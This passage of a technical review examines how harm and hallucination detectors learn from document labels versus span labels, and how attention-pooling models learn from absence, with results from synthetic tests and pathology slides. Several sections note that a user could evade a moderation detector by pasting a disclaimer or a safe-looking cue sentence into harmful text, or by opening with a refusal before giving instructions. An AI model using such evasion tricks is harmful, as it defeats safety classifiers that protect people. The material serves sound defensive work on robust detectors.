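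The other study, *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026), compares pooling token scores with pooling token vectors for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. An existing detector, HaMI, scores each token and averages the top 10% of scores. Fujikawa and Sato's network turns each token into 256 features, keeps the largest value of each feature across the response, and computes one score from those values. The values can come from different tokens, so the network can combine evidence from several parts of the response.

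The main comparison covered three language models and four sets of short-answer questions. The vector-pooling network had a higher AUC than the basic version of HaMI in all twelve combinations of model and question set. Averaged over the four sets, its AUC was 0.866, 0.897 and 0.900 for the three models, against 0.825, 0.870 and 0.876 for basic HaMI. A stronger version of HaMI, which also compares several sampled answers to each question, was slightly better than the pooling network on one model and slightly worse on the other two.

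On answers of up to 1,024 tokens, pooling vectors beat basic HaMI by 0.133 on one model and 0.005 on another. The training sets for those two models contained only 69 and 35 hallucinated answers. The vector-pooling network also differs from basic HaMI in other ways, so pooling vectors may not account for the whole difference.

A comparison with average pooling isolates the effect of taking the maximum more cleanly, because the two networks were otherwise the same. The maximum did better in all twelve combinations. Fujikawa and Sato partly explain this by the training signal. If a response has T tokens and at most s of them activate any given feature, the squared size of the gradient is larger under the maximum by a factor of at least the order of (T/s)². For 100 tokens, two of them informative, that is about 2,500. The proof assumes that uninformative tokens don't activate the feature at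 all, which is unlikely to be exactly true of real tokens.

The network gets a better document score, but no single token's score determines its verdict, because a token can supply the largest value for one feature and nothing for the others. Fujikawa and Sato leave locating errors to future work.

Language models produced the document labels in both of the 2026 studies. Fujikawa and Sato used GPT-5 mini, which compared short answers with reference answers but had to judge long ones from its own knowledge. Neither study used existing reports or bans, so the usual argument that document labels are already available does not apply to them. A model that can judge a whole response can also be asked which part is wrong.

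### Having language models label the spans

Qwen3Guard is a family of guardrail models from Alibaba's Qwen team. One version labels complete texts, and another scores each token as a language model generates it, so that a system can interrupt a harmful response. Training the second version required labels for individual tokens, which Qwen (2025) obtained by finding where each unsafe response first becomes unsafe.

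The method cuts a response off at some token and has language models write several continuations. If the continuations usually turn out to be unsafe, the response may already have crossed the line. A judge model then examines the text up to that point. This second check is important because a harmless opening such as "Here are the steps" can lead to unsafe continuations without being unsafe itself. Once the method has located the first unsafe token, at position t, every later token inherits its label:

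yᵢ = 0 for i < t, and yᵢ = 1 for i ≥ t.

With these labels, the last token always has the same label as the whole response, so the one-harmful-span rule holds automatically. But because each label describes the response so far, many tokens labelled unsafe are harmless in themselves. If a response gives instructions for a weapon and ends with "Let me know if you have questions", the closing sentence counts as unsafe. That suits a system meant to stop the response at position t, but after that point the highlighting would be useless to a moderator who wanted to see only the dangerous passage.

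The labels also contain errors from the models that produce them. The Qwen team labeled whole texts by having several of its own models vote, and the results agreed with human labels at an F1 above 90%. To reduce the remaining noise, the team trained models on one half of the data and used them to correct the labels on the other half, which raised F1 by roughly half a point to one point on average. The team also found that doubling the share of safe examples in training made a model more permissive. The apparent boundary between safe and unsafe can therefore depend partly on the mix of training data.

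TokenHD marks the faulty words themselves. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, applied it mainly to mistakes in mathematical solutions, which resemble harmful spans in that a few tokens can spoil a long text. The labelling works in four steps:

1. Four language models, called critics, each examine a solution several times and quote the parts they consider wrong.
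2. Another model corrects inexact quotations until they match the original text, which succeeds 98.1% of the time.
3. Every token in a quoted part gets a 1 and every other token gets a 0, and the method averages these labels over each critic's repeated attempts.
4. A weighted average combines the critics, with weights that best reproduce a small set of labels from two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3.

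When all four critics counted equally, the combined labels had a token-level F1 of 60.2% against the stronger models' labels. Learned weights raised it to 78.2%, but the combined labels still disagreed with the stronger models' labels on many tokens.

Min and colleagues then trained small detectors on the labels, weighting faulty tokens more heavily because they are rare. On flawed solutions to a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, their smallest detector improved from an F1 of 9.9% to 63.6%. One of the critics, a model about fifty times larger, scored 55.1%. The detectors need much less compute to run because they produce scores directly, without writing an analysis first.

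These scores measure agreement with GPT-5 and o3, which also supplied the reference labels for the test. Human raters gave the mathematics labels an average of 4.63 out of 5, which suggests that the labels are good but does not show what they leave out.

The detectors also did not generalize well, despite being trained on detailed labels. The largest one had an F1 of 64.6% on mathematical solutions by GPT-4o mini, the model that wrote the training solutions, and 41.4% on solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding Gemini solutions to the training data raised the second score by only about one point. Adding training data helped much more with computer programs. A detector trained only on mathematics scored 49.4% and 41.3% on two collections of programming problems, and adding examples of code raised these scores to 73.6% and 70.2%.

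### Cost, errors and what each label teaches

The four kinds of label differ in what a detector can learn from them, even when they describe the same text.

| Label | Cost | Likely errors | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report or ban | Already exists | Unreported harm counts as safe | Which documents or users people acted on |
| Language model's verdict on a response | One reading per judge | Mistakes that the judges share | Which responses are harmful |
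| First unsafe token | Many continuations and judgements per response | A boundary too early or too late | When to stop a response |
| Fragments quoted by critics | Several close readings per response | Missed or badly bounded fragments | Which words are at fault |

Sampling continuations can take a lot of compute. Checking every position in a 300-token response with four continuations each would require 1,200 generations, although a developer could check fewer positions. Using critics takes less compute, but four critics examining a text three times each would still require twelve readings. A developer does this work once, during training, and can then run a small detector on all traffic.

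When people have already produced the document labels, using them saves most of the annotation expense. When a language model has to produce them, the saving is small, because the model must process the entire text anyway and quoting the harmful passage adds little to its output. One careful quotation also rules out far more of the possible span labellings than the label "harmful" alone. The remaining reason to prefer document labels is that judges may agree on whether a response is harmful but not on where the harm begins, for example when an insinuation builds up over several sentences.

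There is little direct evidence on which labels produce the better detector. Liu and colleagues compared training on bag labels and post labels from the same data, and found almost no difference on short bags. The news experiment by Cadigan and colleagues shows that the difference can be large when bags are big and their items share a source. None of these studies compared document labels with span labels written by a language model on the same long, harmful texts.

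Document labels from people can also contain information that a language model's span labels lack. A labelling model that doesn't recognise a euphemism will mark it harmless every time, and averaging labels from several models won't help if none of them recognises it. Readers who understand the euphemism may report the document, and a detector trained on enough of these reports can learn to associate the phrase with harm.

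A developer with both document and span labels can use each to check the other. If people have carefully judged a conversation safe, the one-harmful-span rule implies that any harmful span label inside it is a mistake. A cluster of these conflicts could show that the labelling model flags quotations or victims' replies. If the model finds no harmful span in a banned user's conversation, the conversation may contain a code word the model fails to detect, or messages that are harmful only in combination. Human annotators could review these conflicts instead of labelling every message.

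## Do attention-pooling models obey the one-harmful-span rule?

A model that learns from document labels can also learn from what harmful documents lack. Suppose every safe support chat in the training data contains the sentence "Thank you for contacting us" and no harmful chat does. A model that treats each chat as harmful unless it contains that sentence will label all the training data correctly. But it breaks the one-harmful-span rule, under which a harmless sentence can't affect the label, and a user could escape detection by pasting the sentence into a threatening chat.

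Raff and Holt tested whether widely used multiple-instance models learn from absence in this way. Attention pooling did, and so did three of the four other networks.

### A harmless cue that changes sides

Raff and Holt built artificial bags of items, where each item is a list of 16 random numbers. In ordinary harmless items, the numbers scatter around 0. Harmful items have numbers that either scatter more widely around 0 or are centred on 1, and each positive bag contains one to four harmful items. A third type of item, the cue, is harmless and has numbers very close to −10, which makes it much easier to recognise than the harmful items. In the training data, the cue appears in every negative bag and no positive bag, and in the test data this is reversed.

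Two simple rules fit the training data. One labels a bag positive if it contains a harmful item, and the other labels it positive if it lacks the cue. A model that learned the first rule is unaffected when the cue moves to the positive bags in the test data, but a model that learned the second gets every test bag wrong. Raff and Holt count a model as failing if its AUC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 on the test data.

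Each network was trained on 100,000 bags and tested on 10,000. Attention pooling, MI-Net, TransMIL and a network that links the items of a bag in a graph all had an AUC of 1.000 in training but 0.000 in testing, meaning they ranked every positive test bag below every negative one. By contrast, mi-Net, which keeps the highest item score, had a test AUC of 1.000, as did CausalMIL, a less common network that also relies on the highest-scoring item. The fifth popular design, a Hopfield network, had a training AUC of 0.495. It had barely learned anything, so its test AUC of 0.488 is little evidence of which rule it would follow.

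### How a weighted average learns from absence

A document of two spans is enough to show the mechanism. Let each span have two numbers, the first for threats and the second for disclaimers, so that a threat is (1, 0), a disclaimer is (0, 1) and a neutral sentence is (0, 0). Every harmful training document consists of a threat and a neutral sentence, and every safe one of a disclaimer and a neutral sentence. With equal attention weights, the pooled vector (z₁, z₂) is (0.5, 0) for the harmful documents and (0, 0.5) for the safe ones. The final layer then computes

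s = c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + b,

and labels the document harmful if s is above 0. Nothing restricts the signs of c₁, c₂ and b, so several different settings fit the training data equally well.

| Document | Finds threats: 8z₁ − 2 | Finds missing disclaimers: 2 − 8z₂ | Mixture: 4z₁ − 4z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, harmful: threat, neutral | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Training, safe: disclaimer, neutral | −2 | −2 | −2 |
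| Test, harmful: threat, disclaimer | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Test, safe: neutral, neutral | −2 | +2 | 0 |

All three settings have the same training loss. In the second, the constant of +2 classifies every document as harmful by default, and the negative weight on z₂ lets a disclaimer cancel that default. The mixture fits the training data equally well with smaller weights, which common training methods tend to favour, and it doesn't distinguish between the two test documents. Raff and Holt's cue was so far from all the other items that it probably dominated any such mixture.

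Learned attention weights can make the problem worse, because training on safe documents shifts weight toward the spans that look safest. If the disclaimer in the harmful test document took 90% of the weight, the pooled vector would be (0.1, 0.9), which gives s = −3.2, a 4% probability of harm.

Max pooling over separate span scores prevents this failure. A document with a disclaimer and a neutral sentence scores low only if both spans score low, so a document with two neutral sentences also scores low. Raff and Holt trace the failures to the unrestricted layer after pooling, but restricting that layer would not be enough for attention pooling. Because the weights sum to one, any added span can still take weight from the threat. Averaging span scores instead of vectors has the same problem. A model could give neutral sentences a score of 0.9 and the disclaimer a score of 0.05 with 95% of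 the weight, and the safe training document would score 0.09.

### Tests that require two kinds of item

Raff and Holt also tested whether models could learn a rule that requires two kinds of item, like the address request and the vow. In this pair test, each negative bag contains an item of one kind, and each positive bag contains one to four items of each kind. The cue again switches from one class of bag to the other between training and testing.

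The count test has no cue. In training, negative bags contain one or two items of a single kind, and positive bags contain one or two of each kind. A model can do fairly well by counting, since only positive bags contain three or more items. At test time, negative bags contain 35 to 40 items of one kind, so a model that counts will flag them. Such a model would also wrongly flag a delivery company's chat log with 35 address requests and no threats.

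| AUC as published | Pair test, training | Pair test, testing | Count test, training | Count test, testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-Net | 0.807 | 0.827 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Attention pooling | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.477 |
| TransMIL | 0.949 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Graph network | 0.997 | 0.678 | 0.995 | 0.000 |
| Hopfield network | 0.540 | 0.503 | 0.493 | 0.515 |
| mi-Net | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.744 | 0.496 |
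| CausalMIL | 0.745 | 0.500 | 0.752 | 0.602 |

No network passes all three tests convincingly. CausalMIL never falls below 0.5, but it does no better than chance on the pair test. MI-Net, as published, passes two of the tests but fails the simpler cue test. A model that can learn from absence also breaks the two-kind rule.

The published result for mi-Net on the pair test is probably an error. mi-Net scores a bag by its highest-scoring item, and every positive test bag contains at least as many items of each kind as a typical negative one, plus the cue. Whatever scores the network gives to single items, the highest score in a positive bag will therefore tend to be at least as high as in a negative one, so the AUC can't fall meaningfully below 0.5. MI-Net's figures are also inconsistent. Its test accuracy of 0.000 would require every positive bag to rank below every negative one, which would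 make its AUC 0, not 0.827. Swapping the two networks' AUCs in the published table would resolve both problems. mi-Net would then have an AUC of 0.827, very close to the 0.818 of mi-SVM and the 0.828 of MI-SVM, which also use the highest item score.

Even so, 0.827 would not show that mi-Net had learned to require both kinds, because a model that looked for only one kind would score about 0.84. It would rank positive bags above the half of the negative bags that lack that kind. It would usually rank them above the rest too, because positive bags often contain several such items and so have a higher maximum item score.

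### The cue test on real slides

Artificial vectors might exaggerate the problem, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From Correlation to Causation*, repeated the cue test on whole-slide images of lymph nodes. They strengthened the green in a random 20% of patches in each normal training slide. In the test data, they did the same to the tumour slides instead. All eleven models had a perfect AUC in training. The table compares some of them on the altered test slides and in a separate experiment without added tint.

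| Model | AUC without tint | AUC when the tint changes sides |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.805 | 0.007 |
| TransMIL | 0.835 | 0.001 |
| IBMIL | 0.844 | 0.000 |
| Conjunctive pooling | 0.812 | 0.000 |
| DSMIL | 0.773 | 0.377 |
| mi-Net | 0.801 | 0.805 |
| CausalMIL | 0.809 | 0.808 |
| FocusMIL | 0.871 | 0.868 |

All eight models that use attention fell below 0.5, including IBMIL, which is designed to reduce reliance on misleading correlations. Conjunctive pooling, which combines attention with scores for single patches, also inverted completely. DSMIL may have done better because half its score comes from the top patch, but its results varied so much that the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.776. The tint barely affected the three models that take the maximum.

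CausalMIL, introduced in *Multi-Instance Causal Representation Learning for Instance Label Prediction and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), assumes that each item is produced by two sets of hidden factors: those that belong to the item and determine its label, and those that come from the bag, such as the staining of a slide or, in a conversation, perhaps a user's writing style. The network learns to compress each item into these factors and reconstruct it from them, using information about the bag to separate the two sets. It then takes the maximum over the items' predictions, which prevents it from learning to treat the absence of an item as evidence for a positive label.

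A model that takes the maximum can still fail to learn anything useful. Liu and colleagues trained models on slides from three hospitals and tested them on slides from two others. The AUCs were 0.507 for mi-Net, 0.510 for CausalMIL and 0.788 for ordinary attention pooling. Liu and colleagues found that mi-Net and CausalMIL had memorised individual training patches. Their own model, FocusMIL, which limits how much detail the network can retain about each patch and trains on several slides at once, reached an AUC of 0.872.

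A model that takes the maximum can also mistake a harmless cue for harm when the cue appears only in positive bags. As with the plea "please leave me alone", the model has no safe example to correct it. Liu and colleagues note that attention pooling fails in the same situation. Taking the maximum only prevents the model from mistaking harmless text for proof of safety.

*Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, by Jang and Kwon, sets out theoretical conditions under which a model can learn correct labels for single items. According to Liu and colleagues, Jang and Kwon found that attention-based methods cannot guarantee this, while methods that score each item can.

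### A version of the test for text

In moderation, the cue could be a disclaimer, a polite closing or a helpline number. Refusals are a likely cue in chatbot responses. OutGuard, whose training data count refusals as safe, could treat "I can't help with that" as evidence of safety and miss a response that opens with those words but then gives the instructions anyway. Conversely, if a company drops a standard closing line from its support chats, a detector that relied on that line will start to flag honest users' ordinary conversations.

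A developer can check for both errors with a small experiment:

1. Collect 5,000 safe documents of 20 sentences each. In half of them, replace one sentence at random with a clearly harmful one.
2. Set aside 500 harmful and 500 safe documents for testing. In each remaining safe document, replace a random sentence with the cue, "This conversation follows our community guidelines." Leave the cue out of the harmful training documents.
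3. Train the detector on document labels alone.
4. Score each test document three times: unchanged, with a harmless sentence replaced by the cue, and with the same sentence replaced by an unfamiliar harmless one of similar length.

The first comparison uses test documents without the cue. A detector that learned to recognise harm will have a high AUC, while one that learned only to check for the cue will have an AUC close to 0.5. The second comparison puts the cue in the harmful documents only. The harm detector's AUC should stay the same, and the cue detector's should fall towards 0. With 500 documents of each kind, guessing would usually give an AUC between 0.46 and 0.54, so 0.48 is not a sign of inversion.

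The developer should also count the harmful documents that the detector flags without the cue but passes with it, at the intended threshold. Replacing a sentence keeps the length constant, so dilution should have little effect. If the unfamiliar sentence lowers the scores as much as the cue does, the detector is reacting to something other than the cue, such as the loss of the original sentence.

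Real disclaimers rarely appear in every safe document, but neither Raff and Holt nor Liu and colleagues varied how often the cue occurred. Repeating the experiment with the cue in 50% and 10% of the safe training documents would show how common a phrase must be before it becomes a weakness. Another variation is to compute each sentence's vector in context, which could make even a max-pooling detector fail.

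### What a pass leaves open

Raff and Holt say their tests can find faulty models but can't show that a model is correct. In their results, a method called SIL passed the cue test with an AUC of 0.998, even though it ignores the one-harmful-span rule in training and gives every item its bag's label. Attention pooling failed the cue test but scored a perfect 1.000 on the pair test, which contained the same cue. The harmful items were more distinct in the pair test, which may have made the correct rule easier to learn. A model's success with one cue is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle another.

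The tests also cover only some kinds of rule. *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) names them as its closest predecessor but notes that they do not examine dependence between items, which is the focus of its own artificial data.

Dhrubo, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning*, designed a network, VSA-MIL, to pass the tests. Raff and Holt are among the co-authors. The network turns each item into a vector vⱼ and compares it with several learned patterns cₖ. According to the paper's description, it finds the best match for each pattern and then keeps the weakest of these matches:

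S = minₖ maxⱼ (vⱼ·cₖ) + b.

Adding an item cannot lower the inner maximum, so it cannot lower the score. Since every pattern needs a match, the formula can also express a rule that requires several kinds of item. VSA-MIL had test AUCs of 0.987 on the cue test, 0.873 on the pair test and 0.915 on the count test. However, the paper's pseudocode takes the minimum over items instead of patterns, so adding a harmless item could lower the score of a network built that way.

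Obeying the rule often lowers accuracy on ordinary test data. In Dhrubo and colleagues' comparison on eight older benchmarks, attention pooling had a higher AUC than mi-Net on seven and also beat CausalMIL on seven. However, VSA-MIL did better than attention pooling on five of the eight and tied on one. On six collections of medical images, DSMIL had a higher AUC than VSA-MIL on four, with the largest gap on brain scans (0.984 against 0.870). Dhrubo and colleagues attribute such gains to signals the rule forbids. They argue that these signals may fail outside the laboratory, though their experiments don't test this explanation, and they concede that models that break the rule may sometimes be better.

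### When there is real evidence against harm

Breaking the rule is an error only if the rule is true of the task. *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024), a paper on explaining such models, argues that the rule is unsuitable for most work on tissue slides. For example, a model that predicts survival has to weigh an aggressive tumour against a strong immune response when both appear on the same slide. In one slide of a head and neck tumour, the paper's method showed that a model had treated the tumour's edge as evidence of a viral infection and its interior as stronger evidence against one. The model's prediction was wrong, so what a model counts as evidence against a label is not always sound.

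They also built a task that requires negative evidence. Each bag contains handwritten digits and is positive if it has more different digits from the group 4, 6 and 8 than from the group 5, 7 and 9. Attention pooling had an AUC of 0.97 and TransMIL 0.98. Max pooling over separate digit scores could not solve this task, because adding a 5 to a bag that holds only a 4 has to lower the bag's score, and adding a digit never lowers the maximum. Attention pooling can lower the score when a digit is added, which lets it succeed here but also makes it fail the cue test.

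A sentence that attributes a quoted threat to someone else is evidence against harm, but only for that quotation. A disclaimer that is merely common in safe documents does not make any threat less harmful. Attention pooling has no built-in way to distinguish the two. If both occur mainly in safe training documents, both can acquire negative weights and lower the score of any threat in the text.

Inspecting a trained model may help show which kind of evidence it uses. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely a model's behaviour matches human-readable decision rules. A developer could apply the same idea to a rule such as "harmful unless a disclaimer is present". A close match would be a warning sign even if the detector performed well on ordinary test documents.

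How much negative evidence to allow also depends on who controls it. A patient can't add immune cells to a slide to change a survival prediction, but anyone can paste a disclaimer into a message. There is therefore more reason to enforce the one-harmful-span rule in a detector for user-written text than in a survival model, even if this causes more false alarms on news reports.

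## What pathology found when it tested attention maps and transfer between hospitals

An attention-pooling model that treats a disclaimer as a sign of safety may give it the largest weight in the document. If the model still flags the document because of a threat, the disclaimer will be the brightest part of the attention map, and a moderator may mistake it for the reason. A pathologist who receives a diagnosis with a coloured map of the slide can make the same mistake.

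Tests have given only weak support to two claims that pathology researchers have often made: that attention weights show where the disease is, and that more elaborate pooling makes better classifiers.

### Why a weight is not a contribution

Papers still commonly claim that attention weights show which patches matter to a diagnosis. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026), for example, describes attention scores as helping to identify the most relevant patches. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) presents its maps only as qualitative evidence, because the model learned from slide labels alone.

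Javed, Juyal and colleagues explain in *Additive MIL* (2022) why attention weights can mislead. A large weight means the model passes much of a patch's vector on to its final layer, which may then count the patch against the diagnosis. Healthy tissue that resembles cancer can get a large weight because it helps rule cancer out. If the model chooses among several diagnoses, the weight doesn't show which one the patch supports. Two patches with moderate weights can also settle a diagnosis together when neither would alone.

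The difference is easy to calculate when a single linear layer follows the pooling. Let aᵢ be the weight of span i and sᵢ the evidence of harm in that span alone. The document's score, before the model converts it to a probability, is

s = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ,

so span i contributes aᵢsᵢ, its weight multiplied by its evidence. If someone deletes the span, its weight passes to the remaining spans in proportion to their own weights, and the score becomes

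(s − aᵢsᵢ) / (1 − aᵢ).

In this invented conversation, the score is 1.36 and the probability of harm is 0.80.

| Message | Weight | Evidence alone | Contribution | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This is only a story" | 0.60 | −1 | −0.60 | 0.99 |
| Threat to burn down a shop | 0.30 | +6 | +1.80 | 0.35 |
| Question about the owner's address | 0.08 | +2 | +0.16 | 0.79 |
| Greeting | 0.02 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

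The disclaimer has twice the weight of the threat but lowers the score. With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags the conversation but would pass it without the threat. Deleting the disclaimer raises the score by 3.54, more than its contribution suggests, because most of its weight then goes to the threat.

A hidden layer after pooling makes it impossible to divide the score in this way. Suppose a model gives a score of 1 when a request for an address and a vow appear together, and 0 when either appears alone. Deleting either message lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each seems to account for the entire score. Their weights might be 0.5 each, which would not show that the model needs both.

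### How often the weights mislead

Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, measured the problem on artificial bags, where they knew which items mattered. The items were short lists of random numbers, images of handwritten digits, or protein measurements from single breast cancer cells. They tested each type of item under three separate label rules. Under the first, a bag was positive if it contained one important kind of item. Under the second, it had to contain both of two kinds, and under the third, exactly one of the two.

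For each of the nine tasks, they chose the five network designs with the highest validation accuracy and trained each 100 times from different random starting points. They then calculated an AUC for the weights, which is the probability that an important item in a positive bag has a larger weight than an unimportant one. They counted a network's weights as poor if this AUC was below 0.65.

| Items | Positive if the bag contains | Mean AUC of weights | Networks with poor weights | Groups of 20 with poor weights |
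|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | one kind | 0.75 | 5.3% | 0% |
| Random numbers | both kinds | 0.59 | 69.3% | 15.3% |
| Random numbers | exactly one of two | 0.72 | 42.3% | 0% |
| Digits | one kind | 0.80 | 1.3% | 0% |
| Digits | both kinds | 0.69 | 12.3% | 6.0% |
| Digits | exactly one of two | 0.84 | 11.3% | 0% |
| Cells | one kind | 0.76 | 6.0% | 0% |
| Cells | both kinds | 0.75 | 10.0% | 0% |
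| Cells | exactly one of two | 0.77 | 10.7% | 0% |

Poor weights were uncommon under the one-harmful-span rule, which corresponds to the "one kind" rows. They were much more common when the label depended on two kinds of item, as with the address request and the vow.

Networks with high accuracy could still have poor attention weights. In the simplest random-number task, all the networks classified every validation bag correctly, but the AUC of the weights differed by as much as 0.74 between networks of the same design. Accuracy and the quality of the weights were almost uncorrelated in seven of the nine tasks. Networks with poor weights typically gave most items almost equal weight and singled out a few that were not necessarily important. This may be because at least half the items in a typical positive bag were important, so a plain average could probably separate the bags.

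The last column shows the effect of averaging the weights of 20 networks of several designs. This removed the poor weights in seven tasks. Averaging 20 networks of one design worked less well, leaving 32% of the groups with poor weights on the hardest task. Haab and colleagues suspect that averaging fails when the networks give high weights to different items.

These percentages may not apply to long transcripts. Each bag held 250 items, and Haab and colleagues report that their results were robust except in extreme cases, such as when one kind of item was very rare, as a single threat in two hundred turns would be.

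### Models that report contributions

Javed and colleagues changed the order of two operations so that each patch has an exact contribution. Ordinary attention pooling adds the weighted vectors and then applies a final network g:

s = g(a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ).

Their additive version applies g to each weighted vector and then adds the results:

s = g(a₁h₁) + g(a₂h₂) + … + g(aₙhₙ).

Each term can be positive or negative, and a model that chooses among several diagnoses produces a separate term for each diagnosis. But the final network receives patches one at a time, so it cannot learn that two patches together are stronger evidence than the sum of their separate terms.

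The constraint did not generally reduce accuracy. It raised the AUC of attention pooling from 0.750 to 0.846 on lymph-node slides and changed it by only 0.005 on lung and kidney slides. Maps of the contributions also matched a pathologist's outlines of the tumours somewhat better than maps of the weights from the same model, with a best F1 of 0.47 compared with 0.43. These scores mean that both maps contained many errors.

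The contributions were more useful than attention for finding the cause of mistakes. The model had classified one healthy lymph node as cancerous, and the contribution map showed that the error came from germinal centres, normal structures in which immune cells multiply. The slide's attention map did not show this. Javed and colleagues found the same cause behind false alarms on several other slides. A harm detector with this design could likewise show when victims' replies were raising its scores.

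In a later, less favourable comparison, Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, measured what share of each model's 20 top patches lay inside the tumour. On lymph-node slides, it was 66.8% for the additive model and 76.0% for ordinary attention pooling. On prostate slides, it was 89.2% for the additive model and 83.2% for attention pooling.

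This measure cannot show which map is more faithful, meaning closer to what drives the model. If a model relies on the wrong tissue, a faithful map will highlight that tissue and score badly against the pathologist's outlines, while a map that looks right to a pathologist could hide the mistake.

*xMIL*, by Hense and colleagues, presents a method for explaining a trained model without restricting its final network. The method uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the model's output, dividing the score at each layer among the inputs that produced it. Hense and colleagues want the patch scores to reflect the rest of the slide, distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it, and rank patches by the strength of their evidence. In tests on three artificial tasks and four collections of slides, their explanations were consistently more faithful than those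 from earlier methods. The improvement was largest for predicting biomarkers, which are measurable properties of a tumour such as a gene mutation.

Other methods change a model's input and observe how its output changes, without examining the model's internals. Methods of this type by Early and colleagues (2022), in *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*, identified the important items up to 30% more accurately than explanations built into the models. They need to run the model many times, which takes a lot of compute for large bags.

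Most published maps have not been tested this way. Pathology researchers routinely use heatmaps to validate models and look for new biomarkers, but Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* that the validity of these maps "has barely been investigated".

### Evidence sets and named concepts

Some newer models have to base their decision on evidence that a person can check. ReaMIL, the network by Jung and colleagues that can classify a lung slide from about eight patches, learns which patches of each slide to keep and which to drop. The training loss is lower when the kept patches alone give a confident, correct answer and the dropped patches do not support that answer. It also penalises keeping many patches or patches that lie far apart.

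On lung slides, the model kept about 0.2% of the patches. Given only the dropped patches, it assigned the correct diagnosis a probability close to zero. Using only the kept patches lowered its confidence by 0.119. When Jung and colleagues removed the penalty on dropped patches that still supported the diagnosis, the model kept 92% of the patches. The full version had an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.969 for the model without evidence selection.

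A moderator could use an evidence set like this more easily than a map of weights, because nothing in the rest of the document should lead the model to flag it. But the passages would still show only what triggered the flag, which might be a harmless habit of banned users. Jung and colleagues did not test whether the patches helped pathologists.

Sun, Tessier and colleagues built Concept MIL, a model whose predictions can be explained with phrases that describe cells. It selects the 20 patches with the largest attention weights and measures how closely each matches phrases such as "enlarged nuclei" and "disorganized cells". The final score is a weighted sum of these matches, so each phrase's contribution can be calculated exactly. Its AUC was 0.916 on lymph-node slides and 0.977 on prostate slides, close to the 0.929 and 0.972 of ordinary attention pooling. Between 85% and 87% of the selected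 patches lay inside the tumour.

Three pathologists reviewed the patches from 20 slides and chose the five phrases that best described each slide's patches. On average, they shared 25% to 55% of their choices with the model and 48% to 65% with each other. The model had misclassified four of the slides, and for each of these, at least two pathologists were unsure of the model's answer and wanted further examination. This is encouraging, but four slides is a very small sample.

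Named concepts add another source of error, because the names may be wrong. In an early experiment, patches of fat matched "fibrous tissue", so Sun, Tessier and colleagues had a pathologist check the phrases and removed those that didn't fit. A text model that labelled a joke "statement of intent" would be similarly misleading. *SI-MIL* (2023) uses measured features, such as the shape of cell nuclei, instead of names supplied by a language model. In *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025), Sun, van Midden and colleagues let a network discover the concepts and allow people to intervene.

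### Simple pooling at five hospitals

In *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026) tested whether elaborate pooling helps, using 5,036 slides of stomach tissue from five Korean hospitals. Of these slides, 1,674 showed cancer. In each of five rounds, they trained the models on four hospitals and tested them on the fifth. A pathology foundation model, a large network trained in advance on many slides, turned each patch into a vector of 4,608 numbers.

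The table gives each method's average AUC over the five hospitals, with the same vectors and patch size for every method and no correction for differences between hospitals.

| Pooling method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Largest value of each vector entry | 0.843 |
| ACMIL | 0.839 |
| CLAM, with separate weights for each class | 0.827 |
| Ordinary attention pooling | 0.827 |
| Vanchhay and colleagues' own model | 0.820 |
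| DSMIL | 0.817 |
| RoFormer, which uses self-attention and patch positions | 0.813 |
| TransMIL | 0.807 |

Max pooling, which has no attention weights to learn, ranked first. Its leads of 0.016 over ordinary attention pooling and 0.036 over TransMIL are unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of slides. Its lead over ACMIL is less meaningful, since repeated runs of a single model could differ by about 0.007.

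Vanchhay and colleagues' own model combines information from patches, from 16 regions of the slide and from a graph that links neighbouring regions. Correcting for differences between hospitals and averaging two networks that use patches of different sizes raised its AUC to 0.837. Max pooling reached 0.855 with the same two additions.

The advantage of simple pooling may depend on the quality of the vectors. When a foundation model's vectors already separate tumour from healthy tissue, the pooling layer has less to learn. On a public collection of lymph-node slides, ordinary attention pooling reached an AUC of 0.997 and CLAM reached 0.995 with the same vectors, so a better design could barely raise the AUC on these slides.

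These results don't show that a detector should keep the highest span score. Vanchhay and colleagues took the largest value of each vector entry and passed the combined vector to a linear layer. That layer can have negative weights, so the model can learn from the absence of a feature. In the cross-hospital test by Liu and colleagues, networks that kept the highest patch score did far worse than ordinary attention pooling. Both studies suggest that results at familiar hospitals are not enough to judge a model, but they support different pooling rules.

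Vanchhay and colleagues also tested whether the attention weights in their model were faithful. They removed the most heavily weighted patches from each of the 1,674 cancerous slides, and the predicted probability of cancer fell by 0.104 on average. Removing the same number of random patches lowered it by only 0.0006. When they kept only the most heavily weighted patches, the average probability was 0.035 higher than for the whole slide.

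In this model, the weights tended to identify patches that mattered. But removing random patches is a weak baseline when most of a slide is irrelevant, and on 20% of the slides, removing the heavily weighted patches had no greater effect than removing random ones. Training had also rewarded the model for depending on highly weighted regions, which may have helped the weights identify the patches that mattered.

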